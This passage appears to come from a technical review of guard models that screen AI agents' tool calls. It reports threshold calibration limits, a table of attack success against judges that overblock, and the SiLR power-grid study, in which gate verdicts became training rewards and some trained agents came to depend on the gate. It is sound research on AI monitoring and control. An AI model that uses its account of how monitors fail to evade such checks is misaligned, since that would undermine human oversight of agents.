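Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones, using half the examples to set each judge's threshold and half to test it. When the limit was set at missing 5 per cent of harmful instructions, the procedure set every threshold so low that the judges blocked everything. Even a perfect judge would have blocked everything, because the sample was too small. Under the standard formula for this kind of calibration, the lowest limit possible with n harmful examples is 1/(n + 1). Half of 35 is about 17 examples, which gives a lowest limit of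 about 1/18, or 5.6 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed 1 per cent of harmful instructions but blocked 78 per cent of ordinary ones.

Ray then put judges in front of a working agent for 949 runs per condition.

| judge | calls blocked | attacks that succeeded | tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 45 | 25.4% |
| model with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
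| model with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one interfered much less, but its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. Both were small models run locally, so these results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models could do as judges. Those models would still be limited by the available information.

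### What the model learns from a refusal

Refusing a tool call changes the text the model reads for the rest of the run, but not the model's weights. The model starts the next run with the same tendencies, and the company pays again for the refused call and the retry. Many companies cannot change the weights because they rent the model from its developer.

Someone who can train the model can use the rules' verdicts as rewards. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that manage a simulated power grid. Each run starts with overloaded lines, and the agent needs several actions to relieve them. A gate tests each proposed action on a copy of the simulator. It passes an action that leaves no overloads, or one that makes progress, meaning that it overloads no new line and increases no existing overload by more than about 5 per cent.

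The definition of progress matters because the agent starts in a state that already violates the rules. A gate that permitted only actions leading straight to a safe state blocked every first step, and the agent recovered in 0 of 21 runs. Gates that prevented the total overload from rising, or allowed only a small rise, did better, with at most 9 recoveries. But the total can fall while one line's overload grows. If two lines are each overloaded by 10, an action that changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1 reduces the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on one line. With the gate that checked each line separately, the agent recovered in all 21 runs.

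For training, Zhou and colleagues turned the same line-by-line information into a reward. An action that makes progress earns up to 0.6 for clearing overloads and up to 0.3 for reducing those that remain, and loses up to 0.3 if a remaining one gets worse. They compared this with a reward based only on the share of overloaded lines that an action clears. For two lines, each overloaded by 10, the rewards are:

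| effect of the action | line-by-line reward | reward for the number cleared |
|---|---|---|
| clears one line, halves the other overload | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| clears one line, raises the other overload to 10.4 | 0.288 | 0.5 |
| halves both overloads | 0.15 | 0 |

The simpler reward cannot distinguish the first two actions and gives nothing for the third, although all three pass the gate.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the nine hardest scenarios with the gate on, then tested it with the gate off. The untrained model recovered in 77.8 per cent of runs. Training with the line-by-line reward raised this to 84.4 per cent. Training with the gate's three verdicts alone lowered it to 73.3 per cent, and rewarding the number of lines cleared lowered it to 66.7 per cent. Zhou and colleagues take the two declines as a sign that the model had come to depend on the gate, as the docking agents depended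 on their filters.

These percentages match a test of 45 runs, five per scenario, which would make the improvement three runs. A test on 15 scenarios not used in training gives somewhat stronger evidence. Without the gate, the model trained with the line-by-line reward recovered in 14 of them and the untrained model in 9 (one-sided p = 0.04).
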